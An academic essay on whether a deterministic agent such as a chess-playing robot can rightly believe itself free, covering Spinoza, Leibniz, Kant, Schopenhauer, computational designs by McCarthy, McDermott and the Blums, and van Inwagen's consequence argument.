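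Spinoza gave the same explanation in his *Ethics*. In the appendix to the first part, he derives the belief in free will from two premises that he thinks everyone must accept: people are born ignorant of the causes of things, and they seek their own advantage and know that they do. He returns to the infant and the drunk in *The Reading Selection from The Ethics*, a passage from the third part, where he also discusses people who admit that violent desires carry them away but think they are free when a desire is mild, because they can check it by thinking of something else. Spinoza holds that both the mild desire and the thought that displaces it have causes.

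Spinoza also appeals to dreams. We sometimes dream that we decide to speak, and the decision seems as free as any we make when awake, although we say nothing. He thinks it would be foolish to conclude that the mind makes two sorts of decision, one illusory and the other free. He concludes instead that people who believe they act from a free decision "dream with their eyes open". The example shows that a decision can feel free without being free. It doesn't show that waking decisions are never free, since we can also dream of things that really happen when we are awake.

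Spinoza accepted some kinds of freedom. Tschirnhaus had said that a person is free if no external cause constrains him. Spinoza replied that people are sometimes unconstrained, if "constrained" means acting against one's will. He denied only that anyone ever acts without necessity. He therefore thought people were wrong to believe that they are exempt from necessity and that, given all the causes, they could still either do a thing or not do it. He kept the word "free" for whatever acts from the necessity of its own nature alone. Strictly, only God does that, but he thought people come closer to it when they act from understanding. He might have judged the robot's claim "I worked that out myself" less harshly than its claim "it is up to me".

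### Why the belief is false and why people have it

Spinoza argued that the belief is false because every finite thing has a finite cause, which has a finite cause of its own, and so on without end. An act of will is a finite thing, so something else always determines it. This argument does not depend on his example of the stone, which he used to explain why people fail to notice that their will is determined.

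Melamed (2017), in *The Causes of Our Belief in Free Will*, finds three conditions in Spinoza's explanation: we have desires and volitions, we are conscious of them, and we do not know what causes them. An agent without volitions would have nothing to regard as free, and an agent unaware of its volitions would form no beliefs about them. An agent that knew every cause of its volitions would experience them as we experience the movement of our bodies in a lift. Melamed argues that Spinoza thought the three conditions together were enough to produce the belief.

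Melamed illustrates the third condition by raising his right hand. He knows he wanted to illustrate a point, but he finds it hard to say why he chose his right hand when his left would have done just as well. The causes we know of usually narrow our options without singling out one action. According to Melamed, we experience this gap between the known causes and the action as freedom, and because we make thousands of such choices a day, we constantly confirm the belief that we are free. Spinoza called this prejudice innate. Melamed takes him to mean that we are born into the three conditions, because if we were born with the idea of free will itself, Spinoza would have had nothing to explain.

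If this is right, the strength of our conviction is no evidence that we are free, since we would be equally convinced if we were not. That alone does not make the belief false, because people can hold true beliefs for bad reasons. To conclude that it is false, Spinoza also needed his determinism, which we have stipulated for the robot.

### Not seeing causes and seeing that there are none

The explanation is weakest at the step from ignorance to belief. Not perceiving the causes of a choice is different from perceiving that it has none. A woman who hears a knock and doesn't know who is there does not conclude that nobody knocked. Likewise, the stone could notice that it is moving without forming any opinion about what started it.

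Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz relied on this difference in his *Theodicy* (1710), where he imagined, much like the stone, a compass needle that enjoys turning north. The needle would think that it turned independently of any other cause, because it would not perceive the movements of the magnetic matter around it. Leibniz was replying to René Descartes, who had appealed to a vivid inner feeling to prove that our free actions are independent. Leibniz argued that we cannot strictly feel our independence, because the causes of our decisions are often imperceptible. When we leave a room, for example, something makes us put one foot forward before the other, but we hardly ever know what.

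The needle is unaware of something acting on it now, whereas Spinoza's stone is unaware of its past. Leibniz also drew a different conclusion from Spinoza's. He called the soul "a kind of spiritual automaton" and thought that everything it does is certain beforehand, but he still thought people could be free. In his view, reasons incline the will without necessitating it, and freedom requires spontaneity and judgement rather than independence from causes. The needle is not free because it has no judgement, but a person who makes the same mistake about causes could still be right to call herself free.

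Ignorance alone does not give the stone a belief, but Spinoza's theory of ideas supplies part of what is missing. Spinoza thought that having an idea already involves affirming it, with no separate act of assent, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza* explains. A child who imagines a winged horse therefore believes that it exists, unless the child has another idea that rules it out. Likewise, the stone has an idea of itself moving because it wants to, and no idea that contradicts this. That would explain why it believes that its wish keeps it moving, but not why it believes that *only* its wish does, because lacking the idea of a push is not the same as having the idea that there was no push.

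To reach that further belief, the stone has to assume that it would know about any other cause. Similarly, when a railway timetable shows no train at three o'clock, we conclude that none runs then because we assume the timetable is complete. We would not conclude this from a torn page. Spinoza's explanation works for agents that wrongly assume their knowledge of themselves is complete. People don't always assume this. A man with a sudden craving for salt may well suspect a cause in his body that he cannot feel. Psychology experiments in which researchers secretly steer people's choices bear on how readily people make the assumption.

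Melamed discusses a related difficulty. Spinoza believed that everything, including a table, strives to go on existing, and we are ignorant of most of the causes of a table's striving. Yet nobody thinks that tables have free will. If a table suddenly slid across the room, we would look for a magnet or a hidden wire. Melamed answers that, according to Spinoza, we attribute desires only to things we consider similar to ourselves. This explains why we treat people and tables differently, but it doesn't solve the original problem, because we could look for unknown causes of our own unexplained choices just as we would for the table's movement.

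Spinoza said that people attribute their actions to "the will", as if this were a power that starts things without being caused to. He thought they had no idea what they were talking about. But someone who accepts that such a power exists is more than ignorant, because they hold a positive belief about where choices come from.

### Whether the stone believes anything about itself

Spinoza stipulates that the stone has thought and knowledge. By the standards we applied to the chess robot, the stone has very little that could count as a self-belief. Perry stopped his cart when he realised that he was the one making a mess, but the stone would follow the same path whatever it thought about itself. It also has no idea of stopping or turning, which it would need to believe that alternatives were open to it. At most it believes that it is moving because it wants to, which is a belief in authorship.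 The robot compares castling with the pawn push and moves its arm according to the result, so it is a much better candidate for the belief that Spinoza considered false.

The idea of a stone with beliefs would have troubled Spinoza less than it troubles us, because he thought that every body has a mind. Melamed argues that he was even committed to the view that rocks have some awareness of their own minds. The Latin verb Spinoza uses for the stone's knowledge is one he usually keeps for advanced knowledge, which suggests that he meant the stone only as a thought experiment. Melamed is still inclined to read it as an instance of a principle that applies to every individual thing. Readers who do not share Spinoza's theory of mind can still use the example to understand how an agent with beliefs about itself could be mistaken about their causes, but they will need another account of how it came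 to have those beliefs.

### Schopenhauer's reply and Kant's automaton

Arthur Schopenhauer retold Spinoza's story in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818) and added that the stone would be right. He agreed that the stone's flight was necessary, but he thought that the inner nature of everything is will, which is weakest in stones and strongest in people. On this view, the weight and rigidity we observe in the stone are the same in kind as the willing we know in ourselves, and the push is to the stone what a motive is to a person. Viljanen explains in *Schopenhauer, Arthur (1788–1860)* that Schopenhauer saw no deep difference between a natural force that obeys causes and a conscious will that obeys motives.

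Schopenhauer thus judged the stone's belief differently without disputing what caused its flight. In his view, the stone is right that it flies of its own will, but it would be wrong to think that nothing determined its flight. We can accept this distinction between freedom as authorship and freedom as exemption without accepting that stones have wills. But Schopenhauer's version gives authorship to everything. If even a stone flies of its own will, we learn nothing about the chess robot from hearing that it castled of its own will.

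In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant considered what would follow if God had created people and they were nothing more than what they appear to be in time, where natural causes govern everything. A human being would then be a puppet or an automaton, built and wound up by a supreme craftsman. Self-consciousness would make it a *thinking* automaton, but it would be deluded if it mistook its consciousness of its own spontaneity for freedom. Kant conceded that we could call it free in a comparative sense, because the nearest causes of its movements, and many of the earlier ones, would lie inside it. He had a low opinion of this kind of freedom, since a turnspit, a device that rotates roasting meat, also moves by itself once wound up.

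This automaton resembles the chess robot much more than the stone does, since it has a maker and runs on internal causes. Its mistake also differs from the stone's, because it does not depend on ignorance. In Kant's view, an automaton that had studied its own blueprints would be equally deluded if it called its spontaneity freedom, because someone else would still be the first cause of its movements. Compatibilists deny that an agent must be the first cause of its acts to be free, so they can accept everything Kant says about how the automaton works and still reject the word "delusion".

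### What the agent would believe if it learned its causes

If ignorance helps to produce the belief, an agent that lost its ignorance should lose the belief as well. Someone could tell the stone that a push determines its flight, or the stone could perceive the push and its effects for itself. Being told would not by itself close Melamed's gap, just as a woman who accepts determinism may still have no idea why she raised her right hand. If Spinoza's explanation is correct, a general belief in determinism should therefore barely affect the feeling of freedom, while detailed knowledge of what caused a particular choice should remove the feeling for that choice. Similarly, a line in the robot's memory stating that its program is fixed need not affect the routine that reports two available moves, but the robot could learn from a full record of its evaluations why it castled.

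Spinoza warned that people do not easily free themselves of the prejudice that they have free will. In the *Ethics* he compares it with the way the sun looks about two hundred feet away, even after we learn its true distance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for Spinoza, we will always experience the will as free even if we know that it is not. However, an astronomer to whom the sun looks close does not believe that it is close, so the comparison better supports the claim that the experience persists than the claim that the belief does. Melamed acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete, because we readily accept the correction about the sun but find it extremely hard to accept a similar one about ourselves.

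J. G. Fichte argued in 1797 that Spinoza could only have thought his philosophy and could not have believed it, because in everyday life he had to regard himself as free. Melamed tends to agree that, on Spinoza's account, nobody ever escapes the belief in free will, but he denies that this is a reason to reject determinism. He imagines Benedictus, a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who checks his front door twenty or thirty times whenever he goes out. Benedictus accepts his diagnosis, but if asked a second before the twentieth check whether he can choose not to check, he says that he can. Melamed argues that Benedictus would be choosing to live under an illusion if he rejected the diagnosis because of this conviction. That seems right, but Benedictus may still be correct that he can choose not to check. Therapists treat the disorder partly by having patients practise leaving the door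 alone, and some patients manage it.

Spinoza claimed not to hold this belief. Tschirnhaus had asked who could deny, without contradicting his own consciousness, that he could want to write or not want to. Spinoza answered that he did deny it, without contradicting his consciousness, by which he meant his reason and experience. If he was sincere, the belief is hard to give up but not quite universal.

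### Whether the false belief does good

Saul Smilansky defends illusionism in *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), arguing that people have illusory beliefs about free will and that it is morally right not to disabuse them. He agrees with compatibilists that what people choose differs importantly from what merely happens to them. But he thinks determinism makes this difference shallow from an ultimate point of view, and that people who fully understood this would lose much of their self-respect and sense of achievement. Derk Pereboom replies that a good deal of our self-worth never depended on the will, since we also value beauty, physical ability and intelligence that we did not choose. James Lenman thinks Smilansky overstates the problem, and that the difficulties he describes are more practical than metaphysical.

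Spinoza expected the truth to have a better effect, because he held that the mind has more power over its emotions the more it understands things as necessary. Whichever of them is right, usefulness does not make a belief true. If a chess robot played better because it believed itself free, its programmer would have a good reason to install the belief, but the robot would have no more evidence for it than before.

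## The view that a machine that weighs its options will believe itself free

Spinoza attributed the belief in freedom to what people fail to notice about themselves, but some computer scientists have attributed it to how an agent chooses. An agent deliberates when it compares actions and their consequences in order to choose one. To do this, it has to treat each action as something it might do, even if its program already fixes which one it will pick. On this view, a machine that deliberates and keeps track of its own deliberation will come to believe itself free without anyone installing the belief. John McCarthy, Drew McDermott, and Manuel and Lenore Blum each described a design in enough detail to check whether the belief follows.

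### Greedy John

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the simplest version of this view in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002). He divided the mechanism that produces an agent's actions into two parts. The first determines which actions are possible and what each would lead to. The second selects the consequences the agent likes best and performs the action that leads to them.

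McCarthy expressed this in situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. Result(e, s) stands for the situation that follows if event e happens in situation s. From the values of Result alone, we could work out what would follow if the chess robot castled or pushed the pawn, but not which it will do. A theory that gives only these values is non-deterministic, because it describes a tree of possible futures without specifying which will happen. Occurs(e, s) means that event e actually happens in situation s. A theory that specifies what occurs in every situation is deterministic and leaves only one possible future.

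Two more terms complete the vocabulary. Prefers(actor, s1, s2) means that the agent prefers the first situation to the second, and Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) stands for whichever of two actions the agent picks in situation s. With slightly tidied notation, McCarthy's two formulas are:

```
(1)  Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

(2)  Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
         if Prefers(actor, Result(Does(actor, a1), s),
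                           Result(Does(actor, a2), s))
         then a1 else a2
```

Under the first formula, the agent does whatever it chooses. Under the second, it chooses a1 if it prefers the situation a1 would lead to, and otherwise chooses a2.

McCarthy's example is a man called greedy John, who always prefers a situation in which he is richer. In situation S0 he can do A1, which leads to a situation S1 where he has $2 million, or A2, which leads to a situation S2 where he has $1 million. Because he is richer in S1, he prefers S1 to S2. By the second formula, his choice between A1 and A2 is therefore A1. By the first formula, he does what he chooses, so we can conclude:

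```
Occurs(Does(John, A1), S0)
```

The derivation is deterministic, but the theory still includes A2 and the million dollars it would have brought, because John needs them to make the comparison. The deterministic process thus uses a non-deterministic theory of what each action would lead to. This is why we can say both that John can do A2 and that he will do A1. An earlier paper, McCarthy (2000), has the motto "I can, but I won't."

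McCarthy argues that John can regard two futures as possible without making a mistake, even though only one is, because the situations an agent considers are approximations that leave out most of what is true. John's picture of S2 includes his bank balance but not the state of every neuron that will lead him to reject it. Both futures are consistent with the little that the picture contains. He would be mistaken to claim that both were consistent with the complete state of the world, but he does not need that claim in order to choose.

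### Comparing and looking up

McCarthy contrasted this procedure with a situation-action rule, which goes straight from a situation to an act without comparing consequences. An animal that blinks when something approaches its eye follows such a rule, and McCarthy did not count this as free will, even though blinking avoids an injury. He did count weighing the advantages of pushing through some bushes against the danger to one's eyes. He also noted that comparing consequences is often too slow, and that much of the point of training is to replace it with an automatic response. A skilled driver who brakes before thinking has less of McCarthy's kind of freedom at that moment than a learner who is wondering what to do.

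The usual program for noughts and crosses considers its possible moves. But the game has so few positions that another program could look up each one in a table and play the move listed there. The two programs could play identically in every game, yet only the first would have free will in McCarthy's sense. He concluded that this kind of freedom depends on a system's structure and not just on its behaviour. The same distinction decided whether the chess robot had worked out its move or taken it from a list of openings.

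Someone had to fill in the table, perhaps by comparing the consequences of every move, but the program that uses the table did not do that comparing. Such tables also quickly become impractical. Ken Thompson had built chess programs that looked up endings with five or fewer pieces, and McCarthy thought direct lookup was infeasible beyond that. Programmers have since compiled tables for seven pieces, but a table for the full game remains far out of reach. McCarthy conjectured that any successful chess program must compare alternatives.

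An animal's behaviour in new cases can be good evidence of its structure, even though behaviour does not define structure and different structures can produce identical behaviour. McCarthy proposed an experiment with apes to show this. An ape moves a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf, and a baffle deflects the prize either to the ape or to a rival. With a single baffle, the ape could learn a rule connecting the baffle's position with the right move, so McCarthy suggested six baffles, which can be set in 64 ways. If an ape trained on 32 of these settings could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that it was following the prize's path in its mind.

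Greedy John has no beliefs about his freedom. McCarthy noted that his formulas describe Greedy John making a choice but do not represent him as knowing that he has choices. He thought that chess programs have this simple kind of free will but that existing ones were not conscious of it. To make a program conscious of its free will, a designer would have to let it examine the stage at which it has identified its options. It could then report that it had several options and was trying to find out which led to the best result. McCarthy held that such a report, whether spoken or only considered inwardly, *is* the human sensation of free will.

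McCarthy sketched a further step in which an agent compares how much choice different situations would give it. One situation is at least as free as another if the agent could bring about from it everything that a single action could bring about from the other. Someone might drive to work instead of cycling so that she can shop on the way home if she wants to. To reason like this, she has to think about the options she will have later as well as the results of what she does now. People sometimes want fewer options, as when they burn their bridges or make marriage vows, but McCarthy said the conditions for this were too difficult for him to formalise.

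The machine needs McCarthy's additions to believe itself free. Like the entry about Unit 7, a chess program's labels for White's and Black's moves can be accurate without giving the program a belief about itself. So the machine must both weigh its options and represent them as its own.

### The robot and the bomb

In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a chapter of his 2001 book *Mind and Mechanism*, Drew McDermott started with a robot that does represent itself. The robot predicts what will happen using a model of the world that includes the robot's current situation. One symbol in the model, R, stands for the robot. When the robot detects an object, it records that R knows the object is there, and when it has a plan, it makes predictions by assuming that R will carry the plan out. R is connected to the robot's own perception and movement, so it does what the entry about Unit 7 could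 not.

A robot knows that it is standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse. It has no plans to move, and its model predicts that the bomb will explode and destroy the robot. But the robot has a standing order to avoid damage, so whenever it predicts that it will be damaged, it discards its current plan and looks for a safer one. It finds one and rolls out of the room. An observer could describe all of this as a simple chain of causes that runs from perception to a tentative prediction and then to a change of plan.

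McDermott argued that the robot cannot represent this chain accurately. One link is the robot's prediction, which it makes by running the model. To represent that link fully, the model would have to contain a complete model of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. The robot might try to predict its own behavior by simulating itself on a faster processor. But at some point the simulated robot would also look for a faster processor, and the simulation could not keep up. If the robot read through its own program instead, it would eventually reach the instruction to read through its own program.

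According to McDermott, the most the robot can conclude is that it will be destroyed if it stays and will survive if it rolls away. Reaching this conclusion causes it to roll away. The robot can therefore model everything else, including the bomb, as governed by causes, but it has to model its own next action as "open" or "still being solved for". McDermott said that the robot must mark itself as exempt from causal laws when it predicts its own actions. By "must" he meant that a sensible designer would build it this way and that evolution would be unlikely to produce anything else, because a model without this distinction would be useless for controlling behaviour.

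He concluded from this that any system that models its own behaviour, uses the model to select its actions and has beliefs about its own decisions "will believe that its decisions are undetermined". He then proposed that free will is nothing more than this, and that a system has it if and only if it makes decisions using causal models in which it has marked the symbols for itself as exempt from causality. By this definition, people have free will, and probably many other mammals do too.

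### Whether the robot can predict itself

In *Virtual Reality and McDermott's Model of the Mind* (2005), a University of Alberta thesis, Jim Stenberg defends McDermott's general approach but finds two faults in the argument. The first concerns a robot thrown out of an aeroplane with no way to slow its fall or call for help. It can model its own behaviour and keep comparing actions, but it will hit the ground whatever it does, so it would be odd to conclude that it is free. Stenberg therefore adds the condition that at least some of the available actions must lead to different outcomes.

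McDermott had used almost the same example. He wrote that a person falling from an aeroplane may debate whether to go up or down but knows that the debate has no effect, and that people lose their freedom when they stop believing that their decisions depend on their deliberation. He thought the same could happen to an alcoholic who has decided to drink on every previous morning and no longer regards today's decision as a real one. So McDermott agreed with Stenberg about the case, but his definition omits the condition that his example calls for. The falling robot could still mark R as exempt from causal laws, but it would have no choice that affects whether it survives. This suggests that having such choices matters more to the ordinary idea of freedom than the exemption does.

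Stenberg also objects that a model can be accurate enough without being complete. Suppose McDermott's robot imagines a simpler robot, R0, that sees a bomb, predicts its own destruction and leaves. R0 is not an exact model, because the real robot is modelling another robot and R0 is not. So the real robot could imagine R1, which models R0, and then R2, which models R1. Each model is closer than the last, and only an infinitely deep one would be exact. But every robot in the series leaves the room, so the real robot could stop at any of them and correctly predict that it will leave too. Stenberg concludes that McDermott was wrong to say that the robot cannot accurately model its own decision.

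This is a good reply to the argument from regress. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews took avoiding the regress to be the reason for treating the robot's symbol as a special case, and if that were the only reason, Stenberg's series would remove it. But McDermott's point about control gives the robot another reason to leave its action open. Its standing order takes effect when it predicts that it will be damaged. If it used R0 to predict that it would leave, it would no longer predict damage, so the order would not take effect. Unless something else made it adopt the plan that R0 followed, it would stay beside the bomb, still predicting that it would leave. To choose usefully, the robot has to keep considering what would happen if it stayed and what would happen if it left, which it can do without assuming that its choice has no cause.

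Stenberg then offers an alternative argument for McDermott's conclusion, based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice. The robot faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable computer scientist has already predicted its choice by putting a duplicate of the robot in the same situation. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the robot would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The robot can no longer affect what is in the boxes.

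R0 cannot work out what the scientist has done. It reasons that, whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes will bring $1,000 more, so it takes both. R1 simulates R0 and sees that a robot that takes both boxes finds the opaque one empty, while a robot that takes only the opaque one gets $1 million, so it takes only the opaque box. R2 assumes that the scientist based her prediction on what R1 would do, infers that the million is already there, and takes both. The answers keep alternating however far the series continues, so the point at which the robot stops matters here, as it did not in the bomb case.

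Stenberg infers that a robot in a complicated world needs some way to make decisions when its model of itself fails. He calls this a "free will module" and stipulates that the robot cannot model how the module works. The robot will then regard at least some of its decisions as undetermined. Stenberg draws the "rather poetic" conclusion that an agent has to be a mystery to itself to be free. He also says the module might in fact be deterministic, so a more powerful computer could predict what it would do.

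The example does show that a robot may be unable to predict its own choice by the method that worked with the bomb. Stenberg acknowledges that this method may be a faulty way to analyse Newcomb's problem, but even if it is sound, the conclusion goes too far. The robot knows that the scientist reliably predicts its choices by watching a duplicate, which is excellent evidence that something about its construction and situation fixes what it will do. It should conclude that somebody else has worked out its choice in advance, even though it cannot do so itself. To conclude that its choice has no cause, it would have to ignore the scientist's reliable predictions, which are what make the problem difficult.

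### Open and exempt

McDermott expected readers to object that he had confused free will with believing in free will, and that by the same reasoning anyone under the delusion of being God would be divine. He replied that he identifies free will with a belief in exemption from causal laws, not with a belief in free will. This keeps the definition from being circular, but it has the awkward implication that the robot is free because it believes something false, since its decisions are not exempt from causal laws.

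Bartlomiej Lenart (2007), in *Hardwired Freedom*, another Alberta thesis, therefore says that McDermott accounts for an illusory belief in free will but not for metaphysical freedom. Dan O'Brien (2003), in *Virtually Philosophy*, says that McDermott's definition gives up any strong libertarian freedom and, with it, the traditional questions about autonomy and responsibility. McDermott admitted most of this. He said that his definition has nothing to do with autonomy or morality, at least at first glance, but that it is the only concept of free will the universe is likely to provide. He argued that freedom is surely not randomness, and that nobody has explained what it would mean for freedom to exist in a world that obeys physical laws. He concluded that since we are certain of something that makes no sense, we should try to explain why we are certain of it.

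It is unclear whether McDermott explained why such a machine would believe itself free. In *A Connecticut Yalie in King Descartes' Court*, Dietrich and Hardcastle (2002) complain that theories based on self-models begin by describing "something like" the thing they want to explain and later drop the qualification without saying so. They were writing about McDermott's theory of consciousness, but his account of freedom has a similar problem. He begins with a robot that leaves its own action open while it makes predictions, which is something like regarding the action as uncaused, and ends with a robot that believes its decisions are undetermined.

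A system can leave an item open for the purposes of a calculation without believing that the item is uncaused. The equation x + 3 = 5 fixes the value of x before anyone solves it, and nobody who has yet to solve it believes otherwise. The robot can treat its next action in the same way. It has to leave the action blank in its model because its own reasoning will fill the blank in, but it may know that its reasoning has causes.

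McDermott acknowledged this a few pages after making his general claim, writing that the robot "may believe that everything it does is caused" but that it will still need reasons for its choices. He imagines a robot that has entered a burning house to save a baby. A second robot, which controls the house, asks why it is taking one corridor and not another, and it answers that there is less fire that way. Asked why it does not want to be destroyed, it might say that its builders designed it like that, but this gives the cause of its goal and not its reason for having it. It has no further reason in its own reasoning, because it simply takes its destruction to be bad. This robot can know where its goals came from and still have to choose a corridor. If McDermott is right about that, marking R as exempt is a rule for one kind of calculation, and the robot can follow it without having a false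 belief about causes.

### The Conscious Turing Machine

The third design is more elaborate and shows in more detail how a machine would come to know that it is deliberating. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, the theoretical computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum (2022) apply it to a robot in a deterministic world. Their Conscious Turing Machine has many long-term memory processors working in parallel, each with its own speciality. At every tick of a clock, each processor submits a small piece of information, such as an idea, a question or an answer. The pieces compete for a place in short-term memory, which has room for only one. The machine immediately broadcasts the winner to all the processors, which receive it at the next tick.

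The Blums compare short-term memory to a stage and the processors to an audience of experts. They call a winning piece of information a conscious thought and say the machine pays conscious attention to it when the processors receive the broadcast. Computation that stays inside the processors, or passes between them by direct links, is unconscious. These are definitions, so we can follow what the Blums say about the machine's conscious knowledge without deciding whether it experiences anything. The original design uses chance, but they make it deterministic by adding a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that produces numbers that look random. Because the machine's lifetime is finite, the generator can supply all the apparent randomness the machine will ever use.

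Suppose the machine is playing chess and several processors suggest different moves. One processor wins the competition with the thought that there is a choice to make and that it deserves careful consideration. The machine broadcasts this thought to the other processors, which respond. The next winning thought might be "Which move should I make, this or that?", followed by "If I do this, then what?" The machine continues until it settles on the move it considers best. Because computation takes time, the machine does not know which move it will make until it has finished, though it knows it will make whichever move it decides is best.

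According to the Blums, the feeling of free will comes from three things the machine consciously knows: that there are choices; that it can evaluate them, as far as it is conscious of them and has time; and that it can rightly take credit for its decisions. These come close to the philosopher Christian List's conditions for free will, which are intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control over one's actions. The Blums attribute the impression of freedom to recognising that there are choices and that selecting one requires further deliberation. They reject the physicist Seth Lloyd's suggestion that the impression comes from being unable to predict one's own decisions.

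The machine knows only part of how it reaches a decision. If someone asks how it came to suggest a move, it can repeat some of what it broadcast, but it has no record of the information that lost the competition or of most of the traffic between processors. Some of its decisions will therefore seem to come from nowhere, and it can only explain them in broad terms or say "I don't know" or "I don't remember". This makes it more like a person than the chess robot is, because the robot could in principle print out every score that led to its move. As in Spinoza's account, the machine is unaware of many of the causes of its choices, but the Blums' argument does not require it to infer that those causes do not exist.

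### What the machine can rightly believe

The Blums define free will as the ability to violate physics, and conclude that no animal or machine has it, since nothing can violate physics. They define the *exercise* of free will as choosing, from two or more options, the one the agent believes has the greatest utility, and say a machine with their design can do this. They also say that a deterministic machine can "rightly and firmly" believe in its own free will. Under their first definition, this would mean that the machine can rightly believe it is able to violate physics, though it is not.

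The machine knows that it has options, that it can evaluate them and that its decisions come from inside itself. All of these would be true of a machine that obeyed the laws of physics in every detail, so none of them is evidence that it can violate physics. A belief in free will by the first definition would therefore be false and not well supported, and the claim fails even if "rightly" means only that the belief is reasonable.

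The claim makes better sense if the machine believes that it is *exercising* free will. That belief is true when the machine has two or more options and picks the one it considers best. This reading is close to the view of the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, whom the Blums quote with approval. He says that our decisions are "genuinely free" when they come from autonomous conscious deliberation, even though they have causes. By his standard, a machine that deliberates in this way is free and doesn't just feel free. The Blums describe their solution as a more formal version of his, but their definition of free will excludes the kind of freedom he describes.

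The three pieces of knowledge also need different amounts of support. The claim that the machine can evaluate its options is about its abilities, and the machine can confirm it by evaluating them. The machine has choices in the sense that the rules of chess permit several moves and it would play any one of them if it judged that move best. The stronger claim that more than one move is consistent with the exact state of the machine and its world is false, but nothing the machine broadcasts to itself while choosing a move commits it to that claim.

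Credit is the hardest of the three to establish. The Blums say that the machine can take credit because its decisions came from inside itself. But Kant's turnspit also moves by something inside it, and the Blums' own account of autonomy shows that an internal cause is not enough. They call a deliberation autonomous when the machine decides on the basis of what it knows, even under threat of pain or death, because the machine knows about the threat and takes it into account. The deliberation is not autonomous if an outside operator controls the decision so that the machine cannot do otherwise, for example by adding a special processor whose submissions carry infinite weight. The Blums compare the result to Robby the Robot in the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956), who has a kind of seizure when he tries to do something forbidden.

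The special processor is inside the machine, so the decisions it forces also come from inside, but the machine's evaluation of its options no longer affects what it does. The machine can rightly take credit for a move only if that evaluation produced it, as it normally does. If an override caused something as obvious as a seizure, the machine could notice and not claim credit. But if the operator's processor submitted "push the pawn" as an ordinary suggestion, the suggestion would win the competition, and the machine, which sees only the winners, might have no sign that anything unusual had happened. In that case, it would sincerely but wrongly take credit for the move.

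Earlier causes fix every move of both the ordinary machine and the controlled one, but the Blums count only the ordinary one as autonomous. That machine can therefore rightly believe itself free, as long as it doesn't take this to mean that its decisions lack causes. In the terms used for the chess robot, it can believe that it authors its decisions and that it had alternatives, meaning options it would have taken had it judged them better.

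### Having options and having no causes

An action is epistemically open to an agent if nothing the agent is certain of settles whether the agent will take it. Castling and the pawn push are both epistemically open to a machine that has not finished comparing them. If the machine also has a self-model, it can believe something like "I have these options and have not yet chosen". All three designs can produce this belief, though McCarthy's first needs the self-knowledge that he left out. The belief is usually true, and the machine can check it by looking at how far its deliberation has got.

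Believing that one has options is different from believing that one is exempt from causes. McCarthy's agent does not need the second belief, and the Blums explain the feeling of freedom without it. Only McDermott says that the machine will believe itself exempt, but his argument supports only the weaker claim that a robot will leave its next action open in its model. It can do that while believing that everything it does has a cause.

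An agent's belief that it has options also lasts only until it chooses. Once the chess robot has castled, "I have not yet chosen" is no longer true, but people go on believing that they could have done something else. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Mark Hadley proposes a design that would support such a belief. His agent values independence and responds to challenges by acting differently. When it also generates such challenges for itself, it builds up a record of being able to do otherwise. A chess robot built this way could point to several games in which it had pushed the pawn only to show that it could.

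Such a record is good evidence that the robot does not always make the same move. But the robot was in a different state for each entry, if only because someone had challenged it or its record had grown. The record therefore contains no case in which the robot did two different things in exactly the same state. Hadley himself says that exact replicas of his simpler automata, set up identically and started at the same instant, would all make the same decision. A robot could keep such a record and also know that its own exact replicas would all make the same decision.

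A machine would need a further premise to conclude that it is exempt from causes, for example that its model of itself leaves out nothing that affects what it does. Spinoza's stone needed this assumption, and deliberation does not supply it. A programmer could build two robots with the same chess program and the same self-model, and give only one of them the premise. Both would compare the same moves and play the same game, and before choosing a move, both would say that they could castle or push the pawn and had not yet decided. If a spectator asked whether an exact copy in the same position would make the same move, the robot with the premise would say that it might not, while the other would say that it would.

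## The view that the belief can be true

A chess-playing robot may expect its exact copy to make the same move and still say, before choosing, that it could castle or push a pawn. Compatibilists think such a robot might be right. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) reports that almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a recent survey described themselves as compatibilists. But incompatibilists have an argument that, if sound, means a robot that castles was wrong to think it could push the pawn, however carefully it compared the two moves.

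### The consequence argument

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known version of the argument that free will is incompatible with determinism. He argued that if determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and events that happened before we were born. Neither the laws nor those events are up to us, so our actions are not up to us either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives one of his formal versions. Let H be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any agents, let L be a statement of all the laws of nature, and let P be the statement that the robot castles. □p means p is logically necessary, and Np means p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true.

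Van Inwagen used two rules. By Alpha, □p implies Np, because nobody has a choice about a logical necessity. By Beta, Np and N(p → q) together imply Nq. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether all life on Earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether all life on Earth ends. The argument then runs:

```
1.  □((H and L) → P)     determinism
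2.  □(H → (L → P))       from 1, by logic
3.  N(H → (L → P))       from 2, by Alpha
4.  N(H)                 premise: the past is fixed
5.  N(L → P)             from 3 and 4, by Beta
6.  N(L)                 premise: the laws are fixed
7.  N(P)                 from 5 and 6, by Beta
```

Lines 4 and 6 imply only that nobody could do anything about the past and the laws, which is hard to deny. They do not imply that the past and the laws had to be as they are.

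We stipulated that the robot is determined, not that the whole world is, but the argument is easy to adapt. The robot has no choice about its program, its state when a technician switched it on, or its opponent's first move. Together these fix its first reply, so by Beta it has no choice about that reply. The reply may influence the opponent's next move, but the robot has no choice about that influence either. The same reasoning applies to every later move, including castling, even if the programmer and the opponent had choices. When the robot said "I could castle or push the pawn", it was right about castling, since it did castle, and wrong about the pawn.

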